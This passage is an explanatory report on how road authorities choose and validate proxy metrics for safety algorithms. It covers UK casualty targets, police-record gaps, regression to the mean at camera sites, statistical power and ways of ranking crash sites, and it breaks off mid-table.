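# Choosing and validating proxy metrics for algorithms that pursue public road-safety goals

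## What does it mean to give an algorithm a road-safety goal?

Road authorities do not have enough money or inspectors to deal with every dangerous junction, driver and lorry. Many use algorithms, meaning fixed procedures that a computer carries out on data, to help choose which junction to rebuild, which vehicle to stop or how long to hold a green light. The public usually wants those choices to reduce deaths and serious injuries, but an algorithm needs a narrower goal, a number it can calculate from data that somebody collects. Officials and engineers therefore use a proxy metric, which is a quantity that people measure or optimise in place of the outcome a policy aims to change. They often make several such substitutions before any program runs.

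### From a public aim to a decision

The Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy* (2026), for example, has two headline targets for 2035. One is to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads of Great Britain by 65%, and the other is to cut deaths and serious injuries among children under 16 by 70%. Both cuts are measured against the average for 2022 to 2024. Rod Dennis of the RAC, a motoring organisation, noted in the department's launch statement, *Thousands of lives to be saved under bold new Road Safety Strategy* (2026), that the country had gone 16 years without national casualty targets.

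The strategy gives the percentages but not the baseline figures, which Highways Magazine's *Official figures show patchy progress road safety* reports as 28,925 people a year, including 2,353 children. The targets therefore mean about 10,100 people and 700 children in 2035. The 2025 counts were 29,918 people and 2,432 children, both 3% above the baseline, so the main target now requires a fall of about 10% every year for ten years.

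Turning a road-safety goal into action by an authority involves five steps: the public aim, the harm to be counted, the recorded measure, the model target and the decision.

The aim is for people to be able to travel safely however they choose, with a long-term ambition that nobody is killed or seriously injured on the roads. This is broader than reducing casualties because it includes the choice of how to travel. The Department for Transport cites surveys in which worry about safety is the main barrier to cycling, especially for women and children. People who give up cycling out of fear have lost some of that choice, which casualty counts don't measure.

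The government chose to measure harm by KSI, the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads in a stated period. KSI leaves out slight injuries, of which there were 97,616 in the year to June 2026 according to Primary Ignition's *DfT estimates 1,579 road deaths in the year to June 2026* (2026), and it counts a death the same as a broken leg. Deaths make up about 5% of the total, so Britain could in theory meet the 65% target without preventing any of them. Deaths and KSI can also move in opposite directions. TRL, a transport research company, reports that deaths fell 4% in 2025, to 1,538, while KSI rose 4%. Scotland instead has separate targets for people killed and people seriously injured (50% each), and another pair for children (60% each), according to Transport Scotland's *Progress towards casualty reduction targets for 2030*.

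KSI is also a count, so it doesn't account for exposure, the amount of travel during which harm could occur, such as vehicle-miles driven or trips walked. If parents stop letting children walk to school, child KSI falls. And because the target applies to one year, it doesn't limit the harm before then. Suzy Charman of the Road Safety Foundation, quoted by iRAP (the International Road Assessment Programme), expects meeting the target to prevent about 95,500 deaths and serious injuries. A straight-line fall from the baseline level in 2025 would prevent roughly 103,000. Nine years of no progress followed by a sudden drop in 2035 would prevent about 19,000, but would also meet the target.

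The recorded measure comes from STATS19, the national collection of police records on injury collisions. It includes only collisions reported to the police, and people have no duty to report all of them. Police forces have also changed how they record injury severity, so statisticians adjust the older figures, and the department revises both the baseline and the 2035 target every year. These revisions are large relative to the changes that people read into the series. The department's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, provisional estimates* put KSI for the year to June 2025 at 29,896. A year later, the department gave 29,604 for the same twelve months and announced a rise of 670 for the following year. Accounts of 2025 seem to disagree for the same reason. Highways Magazine reports that KSI rose 1.5% on 2024, while TRL reports 4%. The smaller rise starts from the 2024 count as first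 published (29,467), while the larger one implies a 2024 count of about 28,800, presumably after revision.

The model target is the exact variable that an algorithm is built to predict, maximise or minimise. A national KSI count cannot be the target for an algorithm that chooses between roads, so an analyst breaks it down. The target might be KSI casualties, or collisions with at least one KSI casualty, per junction or per kilometre, over three years or five. Each version is defensible, but each can rank a different road first. Breaking down the count also takes work, because every collision record has to be matched to the right stretch of road. The department only published a study of whether this is feasible, *Matching STATS19 collision data to a road network*, in September 2026.

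The last step is deciding which places get a scheme. The government has allotted £24 billion to maintain and improve motorways and local roads between 2026-27 and 2029-30. Local authorities manage about 98% of England's public roads by length, so many separate bodies will decide where some of this money goes, and the strategy does not set a model target for any of them.

### The indicators in Appendix A

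The department has set intermediate measures between the national count and the single road. A safety performance indicator usually means a measured condition that people believe causes or prevents harm, such as the share of traffic within the speed limit. Appendix A of the strategy uses the term more loosely. Fourteen of its 17 indicators are "lagging", meaning the data exist only after somebody has come to harm.

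Six of the 14 metrics are counts: deaths, serious injuries, casualties of all severities, people under 25 killed or seriously injured (KSI), KSI among people over 70, and an estimate of KSI in collisions involving someone who drives, rides or works on the roads for a living. Seven are shares. Two of these are the proportion of casualties linked to the most deprived tenth of areas and the proportion of vehicle occupants killed who were not wearing a seat belt. The other five concern collisions in which speed, drink or drugs, distraction or a motorcyclist's poor observation played a part. The last metric is a rate, pedestrian and cyclist KSI per billion miles walked and cycled. It covers only England, although the targets cover Great Britain.

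The three "leading" indicators are the proportion of traffic within the speed limit on 20mph, 30mph and national-limit roads, the proportion of front-seat occupants wearing a seat belt, and the proportion of drivers using a phone. The department intends to assess the first every year and the other two every three years. An authority could try to improve these indicators before anyone is hurt, so they are the most likely to become targets for a model. A police force could, for instance, place cameras where they most increase the share of drivers within the limit.

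No indicator on the list isolates children under 16, although one of the two headline targets is about them. The indicators that are shares can also worsen when fewer people die. Suppose that 100 car occupants die in a year, 25 of them unbelted. If better cars then save 25 of the 75 who wore belts, deaths fall by a quarter but the unbelted share rises from 25% to 33%. Five indicators depend on what police officers record as having contributed to a collision. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain provisional results 2025* (2026) notes that the police have since moved to a new set of "road safety factors" and that the way officers use some of them has changed. A trend across the changeover may partly reflect the change in recording.

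The appendix describes each indicator, gives its frequency and labels it leading or lagging, but sets no target value for any of them. The Department for Transport concedes that further work may be needed to make sure the indicators are helpful and that it has the data to measure them. It is exploring more leading indicators, including how quickly injured people get medical help, the safety ratings of new cars, the share of vehicles with a valid roadworthiness test, and the average iRAP star rating of the most important roads, weighted by traffic. It does not yet have a robust way to collect the data for some of these. A new Road Safety Board, which is to meet at least once a year, will monitor the targets and the indicators together. The RAC was still asking for a delivery roadmap in November 2026, according to Jervis in *UK’s battle for safer roads is in deadlock*.

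### Four jobs and their variables

Most algorithms used on the roads rank sites, target enforcement or inspection, control signals, or route traffic. Few of the programs in everyday use have the number of people killed or seriously injured (KSI) as their target variable.

National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A-roads, had a target to halve the number of people killed or seriously injured on its roads by the end of 2025, compared with the 2005-2009 figure (Office of Rail and Road, the company's regulator, *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the SRN*, 2026). For April 2026 to March 2031, however, the company plans to focus on the locations with the lowest iRAP star ratings, which score a road's design from one to five stars on features such as barriers and junction layout. Ranking sites this way to reduce casualties is reasonable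 only to the extent that preventable casualties occur where the ratings are low.

In enforcement, British police have hosted the National Tutelage Service since 2021. It compares number plates read by roadside cameras with the insurance industry's records and sends a letter to the keeper of any vehicle that appears uninsured. The variable is insurance status, which the service checks by matching records, without a trained model. Of more than 700,000 people who received a letter between 2020 and 2023, 78% became compliant with insurance rules. The strategy gives no estimate of how many would have renewed without a letter, or of any effect on collisions. The department also plans research into whether AI could spot illegal number plates. Such a system would have a trained model, and its model target would be whether a plate is legal.

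Computers optimise most directly in signal control. SCOOT, a system from the British laboratory that is now TRL, controls traffic signals at junctions in London and many other cities. It uses detectors in the road to keep a model of the queues up to date, and it lengthens or shortens each green phase by a few seconds to reduce a weighted sum of delay and stops. That sum does not include safety, which is handled through fixed limits that the program may not break, such as the minimum time for people to cross.

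Private companies control most routing. Navigation services such as Google Maps choose routes mainly by predicted travel time, so they can send drivers down a narrow lane to save two minutes. A road authority that wants safer routes has to influence a program that another organization owns and that was tuned for a different purpose.

A model that predicts how many people will be killed or seriously injured (KSI) on each road next year leaves the roads as they are, and the authority can check it by waiting and counting. A program that optimises a variable selects actions because they change that variable, whether or not they make the roads safer. Suppose that people in one district report collisions more readily than people in the next. A model that predicts recorded collisions can use that difference to become more accurate. A program designed to reduce recorded collisions could succeed by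 making collisions harder to report.

Ranking falls somewhere between prediction and optimisation. The list is a prediction, but an authority that spends from the top down and then judges itself by the figure used to rank the roads is optimising that figure, even if no computer is involved. This exposes it to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people make it a target. A forecast of where people will be hurt also doesn't show where spending would prevent injuries, since the road with the worst forecast may have no affordable remedy.

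### Three goals, three schemes

Even an authority with perfect data on road deaths would have to decide how to use it. Suppose people in a region drive 2 billion miles a year and 10 of them die. The authority can afford one scheme. It could rebuild the junctions on a busy town road, which would prevent one death a year. It could build a new motorway link, which would attract an extra 400 million miles of driving a year at a low risk of one death per billion miles. Or it could put barriers on a hill road that carries 5 million miles of driving a year and has one death every five years. That is a rate of 40 deaths per billion miles, which the barriers would halve. No other road in the region exceeds 30 per billion.

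| Scheme | Deaths a year | Deaths per billion miles | Roads above 30 per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 5.00 | 1 |
| Town junctions | 9.0 | 4.50 | 1 |
| Motorway link | 10.4 | 4.33 | 1 |
| Hill-road barriers | 9.9 | 4.95 | 0 |

The algorithm would spend the money in the town if its goal were "fewest deaths", on the motorway if it were "fewest deaths per mile", and on the hill if it were "no road above a set risk". The motorway link lowers deaths per mile the most, even though slightly more people die, because the miles it adds are safer than average. The barriers would prevent 0.9 fewer deaths a year than the junctions, but an authority might still prefer them because nobody should have to use a road that dangerous. Modelling cannot settle that choice, so whoever is accountable to the public has to make it.

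The first two goals lead to different choices here only because the motorway link changes how much people drive. If total mileage stayed fixed, dividing deaths by it would not change the ranking, and the town junctions would be the best choice under both goals. In practice, mileage does change. Primary Ignition reports that road deaths in Great Britain rose from 1,577 to 1,579 in the year to June 2026, while deaths per billion vehicle miles fell 1%. Over ten years, its figures show a 12% fall in deaths and a 17% fall in the rate.

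The choice of goal also affects particular groups of road users. Motorcyclists accounted for 25% of road deaths in 2025 but only 1% of traffic, according to Mondaq's *UK Road Casualties Remain Low But Serious Injuries Rise*. An authority can lower its overall death rate per mile by adding car traffic on safe roads, without changing the risk to motorcyclists.

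## Why not optimise deaths directly?

Deaths at any one place are too rare to guide an algorithm's choice between places, even when the authority's goal is to reduce deaths. Britain has about 1,500 road deaths a year, but so many junctions that nearly all of them have none in a typical year. Whether a collision kills someone can depend on a seat belt or half a second of braking, so the count at one site reflects luck more than the site's design.

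### Three hundred years at one junction

A junction with a true average of one death every five years would be very dangerous. If deaths there happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k deaths is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where m is the average for that period. Over five years m is 1, so the junction has a 37% chance of no deaths, 37% of one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more.

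Suppose engineers rebuild a junction that averages 0.2 deaths a year and cut the risk by 30%, to 0.14. The chance of five years without a death rises from 37% to 50%. Five years without a death after the work is therefore weak evidence that it made the junction safer, because the old junction had a 37% chance of the same record.

Statisticians commonly ask for at most a 5% chance of declaring success when nothing has changed, and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Even if the engineers knew the old rate exactly, they would have to wait about 300 years for evidence that met both standards. In that time, the old junction would average 60 deaths and the new one 42. A total of 47 or fewer would occur just under 5% of the time at the old rate and about 80% of the time at the new one. If the engineers had to estimate the old rate from the junction's own record, they would need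 nearly 600 years of data from before the work and nearly 600 more from after it.

The test requires 60 expected events, so the wait is shorter where events are more frequent or sites more numerous. An authority that gave 100 such junctions the same treatment could judge it in three years, though it could not tell which of the 100 had benefited. A single junction with four injury collisions a year would need 15 years. If the same junction had 20 hard-braking events a day, a test based on those would take three days, provided that they are also independent and that the treatment also cuts them by 30%.

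Chance noticeably affects even national death counts. FleetPoint's *Road deaths fall 3% in 2025 but serious casualties continue to rise* gives a provisional count of 384 motorcyclist deaths in Great Britain, up 13% in a year, and notes the Department for Transport's caution that it is too early to call this a trend. The caution is reasonable because two years with identical risk would typically differ by about 27 deaths, so a rise of about 44 is large but not extraordinary. In Scotland, cyclist deaths rose from 3 to 7 in 2025, according to Transport Scotland's *Key Reported Road Casualties Scotland 2025*. If the average stayed at five a year, two years would differ by four or more deaths about a quarter of the time.

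### 275 million miles without a death

Makers of self-driving cars face the same problem when they want to show that their vehicles are at least as safe as human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a test fleet would have to drive to show this, using the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark.

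If F is the chance of a death in any one mile driven by humans, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would complete n miles without a death with probability (1 − F)^n. For a developer to be 95% confident that a fleet with no deaths is no worse than human drivers, that probability must be no higher than 5%. This requires at least n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) miles, or about 275 million. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

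This assumes a perfect record. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes far longer than showing that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock give these distances for deaths and for more common events:

| What the fleet must show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
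| No worse than human drivers, after a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect the estimate of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived without that distribution. They used it for the longer distances, but the expected number of deaths over those distances is close to 100, so the approximation is tolerable.

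Measuring injuries instead of deaths cuts the distance a test fleet must drive about seventyfold, but the benchmark is less certain because some injuries go unreported. American drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and perhaps 103 when unreported ones are included. If a developer logs every injury involving its test fleet but compares the rate with the lower figure, the fleet will look less safe than it is.

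### Bad runs and speed cameras

Chance also distorts lists of the worst sites. If 1,000 identical junctions each have a true average of 0.2 deaths a year, about 80 of them will have three or more deaths over five years by luck alone, with some 264 deaths between them. A program that ranks junctions by deaths will put those 80 at the top. Over the next five years, the same 80 junctions will have about 80 deaths, a fall of 70%, even if nothing is done to them. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of sites chosen for an unusually bad record to look better later without any intervention.

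Real junctions differ in risk, which makes a ranking by deaths more accurate, but chance still inflates the counts at the highest-ranked junctions. Suppose that half of 1,000 junctions average 0.1 deaths a year and the other half average 0.3. About 103 will have three or more deaths in five years, and 96 of those will belong to the more dangerous half. Over the next five years, deaths at those 103 junctions will fall from about 354 to 147, or nearly 60%, without any treatment. An authority that treated them would therefore have chosen mostly dangerous sites, but could still greatly overestimate how many deaths it had prevented.

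British speed cameras are a well-known case. Police first used them for enforcement in 1992, according to Allsop's evidence review for the RAC Foundation, and a national programme sped up the rollout from 2001. Areas in the programme could recover the cost of cameras from the fines. In June 2004 a minister told Parliament that deaths and serious injuries at camera sites had fallen by 40%, a figure based on three years of evidence from 24 local partnerships (Hansard, 2004).

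Authorities often put cameras where there have been many collisions in the previous three years. Transport Scotland explains that if they then use the same three years as the "before" period, they risk mistaking regression to the mean for an effect of the camera. The ideal baseline would be three years after the decision to install, but authorities rarely have one. The trade publication TransportXtra calls comparing results with the period just before installation a common mistake.

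*The national safety camera programme*, the 2005 four-year evaluation by Gains, Nordstrom and colleagues, extended the analysis to 38 areas. It corrected for regression to the mean with the empirical Bayes method, which combines a site's own record with the count expected at similar sites. Transport Scotland notes that the evaluation applied this correction to only a subset of the data. It therefore has no corrected figure for the whole programme, and the uncorrected results reflect chance to an unknown degree.

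If a group of sites averaged 80 deaths and serious injuries a year over the long run, but through bad luck had 100 a year when the authority chose them, a later drop to 60 would appear as a 40% fall. The cameras could account for only the fall from 80 to 60, which is 25%.

Some benefit seems to remain after correction. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2005), a separate study of cameras and other speed-management schemes, shares two authors with the 2005 evaluation. It controlled for regression to the mean and general trends, and still found an average fall of about one injury accident per kilometre per year. A later analysis put the reduction in fatal and serious collisions at 27%. Its baseline was the years more than three years before the camera, which avoids the bad run that prompted the installation, but it also included the year of installation. According to the statistics blog Understanding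 Uncertainty, this may have let some of the bad luck back in. The 27% is not directly comparable with the minister's 40%, which counts people rather than collisions.

The argument was still going on in 2013, when the Department for Transport released a letter by its head of statistics about regression to the mean at camera sites. According to Road Safety GB's *DfT provides full draft of letter about RTM at camera sites* (2013), Dave Finney, an engineer who campaigned against cameras, had by then devised his own method to allow for this effect.

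An algorithm that learns which treatments work from uncorrected before-and-after records will rate a useless treatment highly if engineers have used that treatment only at sites that had just had, by chance, an unusually high number of crashes.

### Casualties missing from the police records

Counting serious injuries as well as deaths reduces the noise, because serious injuries are about 18 times as common. But they are recorded much less completely.

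The police record most road deaths. The Department for Transport's *Linking STATS19 fatalities and ONS death registration data* (2025) compared police records with death registrations in England and Wales. Its reviewers looked at 156 registrations from 2021 that had no match in the police data, all from the five most common cause-of-death codes that might qualify. They thought 29 could be deaths that the police should have counted, compared with about 1,400 that the police counted. They could not tell for another 92.

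Even a complete count depends on the definition of a road death. A death counts only if it happens within 30 days of the collision. Someone who dies on day 31 is still recorded as seriously injured, so better intensive care could lower the count merely by postponing some deaths past the cutoff. The rule probably excludes few people. The reviewers came across four such deaths in the same batch, though many of the files had no coroner's notes. The official count also excludes deaths from a medical episode at the wheel, deaths away from the public highway and suicides, but some suicides remain in the count because the coroner reports after the annual deadline. These made up about 3% of recorded deaths in 2021 and 2% in 2022.

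The gaps are much larger for injuries, and they differ between road users. *Linking Police and Hospital data on Road Accidents in England* (Department for Transport, 2012) searched police records for 1999 to 2009 for people admitted to hospital after a traffic accident. *Linking police and health data on road collisions* (Department for Transport, 2025), a small study of south-west England, searched police records for patients of specialist ambulance teams, which go to the more serious incidents. The table shows the share of patients each study found in the police data.

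| Road user | Hospital admissions, 1999–2009 | Ambulance patients, 2019–2022 (first version) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 55% | 44% |
| Car occupants | 50% | 51% |
| Motorcyclists | 44% | 55% |
| Cyclists | 18% | 36% |
| Cyclists in crashes involving nobody else | 3% | 5% |

Cyclists who fall without hitting anything account for most of the cycling gap. When a car or van was involved, 59% of the admitted cyclists in the hospital study appeared in the police data, about the same share as for pedestrians. E-scooter riders may be missing from the police data even more often. The Department for Transport's *Serious e-scooter casualties* notes that they are not obliged to report a collision, and that outside trial areas it is illegal to ride an e-scooter on a public road.

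The police may have known about a patient even if no police record was matched to them. The two sets of records share no identifier, and the hospital data analysts thought they might have missed up to 20% of the genuine matches. In the ambulance study, the first version of the matching method matched 48% of the patients who seemed to belong in the police data. The Department for Transport (2025) then improved the method, and TRL's *PRANA* gives a match rate of around 70%. Much of the apparent under-reporting was a failure to link records, though match rates for cyclists and single-vehicle collisions remained noticeably lower.

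Police officers also misclassify many casualties. Anyone admitted to hospital counts as seriously injured, yet officers had recorded 42% of the matched hospital patients as slightly injured. Allowing for both problems, the 2012 study estimated that police record only about a third of serious casualties as serious.

If the police miss the same share every year, the omission may not matter for the national trend. The 2012 study found no strong evidence that the share had changed over the decade, and concluded that police data were suitable for monitoring trends. *Changes in safety on England's roads* used hospital admissions to question whether serious injuries had fallen between 1996 and 2004 as the police figures showed. Admissions are a proxy too, however, because hospitals can change whom they admit, and the 2012 study found signs that they had been admitting a growing share of casualties.

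A steady gap does matter when an algorithm chooses between places. The police data contain about three of every 100 cyclists in hospital after falling alone, compared with about 58 of every 100 pedestrians in hospital after a car or van hit them. The algorithm would in effect give each of these pedestrians nearly 20 times the weight of each cyclist injured in a fall, so it would give low priority to fixing a surface that makes cyclists fall.

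### When more injuries became serious

Until recently, police officers judged for themselves whether an injury was serious or slight. Most forces now use a system in which the officer picks injuries from a list and the computer sets the severity by the worst one. A broken neck and a broken hand both count as serious, while whiplash and bruising count as slight. The Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain* cites an early analysis in which the new systems added between 5% and 15% to the national total of serious injuries. The extra casualties had injuries that officers would previously have recorded as slight.

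The forces switched at different times. Surrey's police switched in 2012, about half the English forces followed around the start of 2016, and 33 forces had switched by the end of 2024. Nottinghamshire switched in February 2021 and neighbouring Derbyshire in November 2024. Between those dates, a broken hand was probably more likely to count as serious in Nottinghamshire than in Derbyshire. A model trained on the raw counts could treat the 2021 switch as a rise in danger on Nottinghamshire's roads, and a program that used the model to allocate money would favour those roads. The size of the jump also varies between forces. Durham's count hardly moved, apparently because its officers were already checking each casualty's severity carefully.

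The Department for Transport adjusts its figures by estimating the probability that each casualty would have counted as serious under the new system. An algorithm that uses the adjusted figures therefore learns partly from another model's output, including its errors. Adding a year of data changed the adjusted figures by 2% to 8% for forces that had switched in 2019. Data from Northamptonshire had such a large and unexplained effect that the department treated the force as if it had never switched. Errors of that size could easily hide the effect of a modest safety scheme.

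### Children who stopped walking

Even a perfect count of deaths and injuries would not measure how much people are exposed to traffic. *One False Move* (Hillman, Adams and Whitelegg, 1990) argued that casualty figures are a poor measure of how safe the roads are for children. Child deaths on British roads had nearly halved since 1971, although traffic had nearly doubled. Over the same period, the share of English seven- and eight-year-olds who went to school without an adult fell from 80% to 9%.

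*Children's Freedom and Safety* (Hillman and Adams, put online in 2023) gives parents' fear of traffic as the main cause of that loss of freedom. If so, the roads may have become more dangerous for a child on foot while fewer children died. If the risk to each child who walked alone had tripled, the fall from 80% to 9% would still have cut deaths among those children by about two-thirds.

The surveys don't prove that this happened. They cover one kind of journey at one age, and safer cars or better hospitals could explain part of the fall in deaths. Hicks (1993), in *Health Update*, reported on a *British Medical Journal* paper in which pedestrian deaths in England and Wales fell by 67% among children aged four and under between 1968 and 1987, and by 39% among those aged 5 to 14. Few children under five ever walked alone, so the loss of unaccompanied walking can hardly explain the larger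 fall. They may also have walked less with their parents, but death counts alone don't show whether journeys became fewer or safer.

A model trained on casualty counts can mistake a road that people avoid for a safe one. For example, suppose a school has two roads nearby. One is slow, with a pavement and a crossing, and 300 children walk along it every day. A car injures one of them every few years. The other is fast and has no pavement, so no parent lets a child use it and no child has been injured there. The model would predict that the fast road is safer for children, and it would associate a missing pavement with low risk. A program that used those predictions to minimise child casualties could recommend removing the pavement from the slow road too. Dividing casualties by the number of children walking would give a risk for the slow road, but the risk for the fast road would be undefined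 because both numbers are zero.

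## How does the choice of crash measure decide which roads are treated?

Authorities still rank roads by their crash records despite these faults, and the same records can produce very different rankings depending on the measure. For example, Arizona's transport department funded a program in 2001 that let towns and counties sort their sites by crash count, crash rate, severity or cost. Washington and Cheng (2005) reviewed the program for the department in *High Risk Crash Analysis*. Engineers typically work down such a list until the money runs out, so the choice of measure could decide which roads were funded.

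### Five measures

The *Highway Safety Manual*, a reference book that American state highway officials published in 2010, offers 13 measures for ranking sites. Xavier and Cunto (2017), in *Comparative Analysis of Performance Measures for Network Screening*, list them with the data that each requires. Most are versions of these five:

| Measure | Formula | What puts a road near the top |
|---|---|---|
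| Crash count | Crashes observed in the period | Heavy traffic, a real hazard or bad luck |
| Crash rate | Crashes ÷ (vehicles a day × days × miles of road) | Many crashes for the traffic, which often means a quiet road |
| Severity-weighted count | Sum of (weight × crashes) over all severities | Deaths, then injuries |
| Empirical Bayes expected count | w × predicted + (1 − w) × observed | Many crashes in the long run |
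| Excess | Expected count − predicted | More crashes than similar roads have |

An authority needs only the place and date of each crash to use the first measure. For the second, it also needs traffic volumes, which can be rough estimates. In their study of junctions in Fortaleza, Brazil, Xavier and Cunto estimated a year's traffic from one month of data.

The predicted count in the last two measures comes from a safety performance function, a regression that predicts how many crashes a type of road should have, given its traffic and design. In a worked example for Arizona's rural minor arterials, Washington and Cheng use this one:

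crashes per km per year = 0.0024 × (vehicles a day)^0.799

A 2 km road with 5,000 vehicles a day should therefore have 4.3 crashes a year. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the traffic raises predicted crashes by only 74%, and crashes per vehicle fall by 13%. Ranking roads by crash rate does not account for this, so it tends to prioritise quiet roads for treatment even when their crash numbers are normal for their type.

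The empirical Bayes method corrects for regression to the mean by taking a weighted average of a site's observed and predicted crash counts. The observed count reflects the site's peculiarities but is also affected by chance, while the prediction is steadier but omits those peculiarities. The weight on the prediction P is w = 1/(1 + kP), where k describes how much the true averages of sites with the same prediction differ. Among those sites, chance alone gives the counts a variance of P and real differences add kP², so w is the share of the variance due to chance, P/(P + kP²).

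Suppose the Arizona road had 10 crashes in a year. Washington and Cheng give the prediction a weight of about 0.6, so the estimate is 6.6 crashes a year. If the road then had 8 and 11 crashes in the next two years, the weight would fall to about 0.33 and the estimate would rise to 7.9, because three years of high counts are less likely to be due to chance than one.

### Three roads and five rankings

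In a hypothetical example, three roads are each a mile long and have five years of records. The value of k is 0.5, and the authority gives a fatal crash a weight of 500, an injury crash 10 and a crash that only damages property 1.

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles a day | 4,000 | 30,000 | 400 |
| Predicted crashes | 2 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Fatal, injury and damage-only crashes | 0, 5, 3 | 0, 4, 7 | 1, 0, 0 |
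| **Crash count** | 8 | **11** | 1 |
| **Crashes per million vehicle-miles** | 1.1 | 0.2 | **1.4** |
| **Severity-weighted count** | 53 | 47 | **500** |
| **Empirical Bayes expected count** | 5.0 | **10.8** | 0.4 |
| **Excess** | **3.0** | 0.8 | 0.1 |

At site A, w is 1/(1 + 0.5 × 2), or 0.5, so the estimate is halfway between 2 and 8. At site B, w is 1/(1 + 0.5 × 10), or about 0.17, so the estimate is close to the 11 observed crashes. Site B ranks first by crash count and expected count, site C by crash rate and severity-weighted count, and site A by excess.

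Different crash measures can rank the same junctions very differently. Xavier and Cunto ranked 106 junctions with traffic lights in Fortaleza by several measures. A junction's rank by expected crash count typically differed from its rank by excess crashes by 42 places (root mean square). Two lists in random order would differ by about 43. For the ten junctions with the largest excess, the typical difference was 12 places.

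*A new method to conduct hot spot identification* describes the choice between the number of accidents and the potential reduction as an unresolved disagreement, and proposes combining the two. Much of the disagreement goes away once the authority knows how it would treat the road. The expected count suits a treatment that cuts crashes by the same percentage anywhere. If that cut is 30%, the treatment would prevent about 3.2 crashes over five years at B and 1.5 at A. The excess suits a treatment that removes a local fault and so brings the site back to normal for its type, which would prevent 3 crashes at A and 0.8 at B.

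However, the excess does not reflect the danger of a road feature that is included in the safety performance function, because the predicted number of crashes already accounts for it. *Comparison of common methods for determining hazardous locations for improving road safety* (Al-Marafi and Somasundaraswaran, 2024) fitted a function to roads in Toowoomba, Australia, that predicts 51% more serious crashes on a road without a median island (a raised strip between the two directions of traffic) than on an otherwise identical road with one. If each road has exactly as many crashes as predicted, both have an excess of zero, even if a median would prevent a third of the crashes on the first road. An analyst who left medians out of the function would tend to find an excess on roads that lack one.

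### One death on a quiet road

Site C's severity score depends on one death. If the driver had survived with an injury, C would have scored 10 and come last. The severity-weighted count is therefore very sensitive to chance.

The ranking also depends on the weights. With these records, C leads if a death counts for more than 53 damage-only crashes, and A leads if it counts for less. The manual's method bases its weights on the estimated cost of each kind of crash. Those costs usually include a value for preventing a death, which is a judgement about what society should pay and cannot come from crash data. An unweighted crash count still involves a judgement, because it treats a fatal crash as equal to a damage-only one.

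An authority can keep a high weight on death without letting one death decide the ranking if it weights expected crashes instead of recorded ones. Suppose that on roads like these three, 3% of crashes are fatal and 40% injure somebody. The average crash then has a weight of about 20, and multiplying each road's expected crash count by that weight gives scores of about 212 for B, 98 for A and 8 for C. The manual includes a measure like this. But it can miss a road whose crashes really are deadlier than usual, perhaps because trees stand close to the edge, unless the analyst estimates the mix of severities separately for that type of road.

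### A thousand imaginary junctions

The true risk of a real junction is unknown, so Washington and Cheng first tested ranking methods on simulated junctions. They took crash records from junctions in six Arizona counties and fitted a distribution of average crash numbers to each set. They then drew 1,000 simulated junctions from each distribution and generated 30 years of random crash counts for every junction. This let them check how many of the 100 most dangerous junctions each method identified.

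With one year of data, a list of the 100 junctions with the highest crash counts contained between 19 and 59 wrong junctions, depending on the county. The empirical Bayes list contained between 10 and 48. With three years of data, the ranges fell to about 12 to 44 for the crash count and 6 to 39 for empirical Bayes. Three years of crash counts were therefore about as good as one year of data with empirical Bayes. Washington and Cheng recommend using at least three years of data, and up to six if the site has changed little.

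They also say that empirical Bayes can halve the errors, which is near the top of the range in their results. For the list of 100 with three years of data, the method reduced errors by 11% to 48%.

The simulation probably also overstates how well the method works. A real authority has to predict a junction's crashes from those at other junctions. Washington and Cheng instead took each prediction from the same junction's average over many simulated years, including years after the one they were ranking. This amounts to having an almost perfect safety performance function. They justify it by assuming that the analyst has allowed for traffic and design, and they warn that the method's benefit depends on accurate functions.

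Real functions are much less accurate. Al-Marafi and Somasundaraswaran report that theirs scored 25% on a measure of fit for the years they used to build it and 18% for the next three years. Some of the remaining variation is chance, which no function could predict. *Comparative Analysis of Empirical Bayes and Bayesian Hierarchical Models in Hotspot Identification* points out that the empirical Bayes method nevertheless treats the function's estimated parameters as certain. Khattak, De Backer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Crash Hotspot Identification Methods*, describe an earlier simulation by Maher and Mountain in which crash counts did better than model predictions because the predictions could be inaccurate.

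### Eighty roads in Toowoomba

Tests on real roads cannot compare a ranking with the truth, so researchers compare one period with the next. Washington and Cheng's report sets out several criteria, which the two also published in a 2008 paper. Three of them are common in later work:

- Site consistency is the number of crashes in the second period at the sites that a method picked from the first. More crashes mean a better score.
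- Method consistency is the number of sites that the method picks in both periods.
- Rank difference is the total number of places by which the chosen sites move between the two rankings. A smaller total is better.

Washington and Cheng applied the criteria to nearly 3,000 Arizona road sections, divided into nine classes. They used crashes in 2000 to identify the worst sections, then checked those choices against crashes in 2001 and 2002. Empirical Bayes performed best overall and the crash rate performed worst. Khattak and colleagues report that Montella also ranked empirical Bayes first in a 2010 comparison of measures that included the crash count, crash rate, expected count and excess.

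The Toowoomba study is small enough to show what lies behind such verdicts. Al-Marafi and Somasundaraswaran had records of 301 serious crashes on 80 road segments over six years. They ranked the segments by crashes from 2010 to 2012 and checked the rankings against 2013 to 2015. These are the results for the worst 10%, or eight segments:

| Measure | Later crashes per km, added up | Total change in rank | Segments picked in both periods | Combined score (out of 100) |
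|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 51.4 | 186 | 2 | 99.2 |
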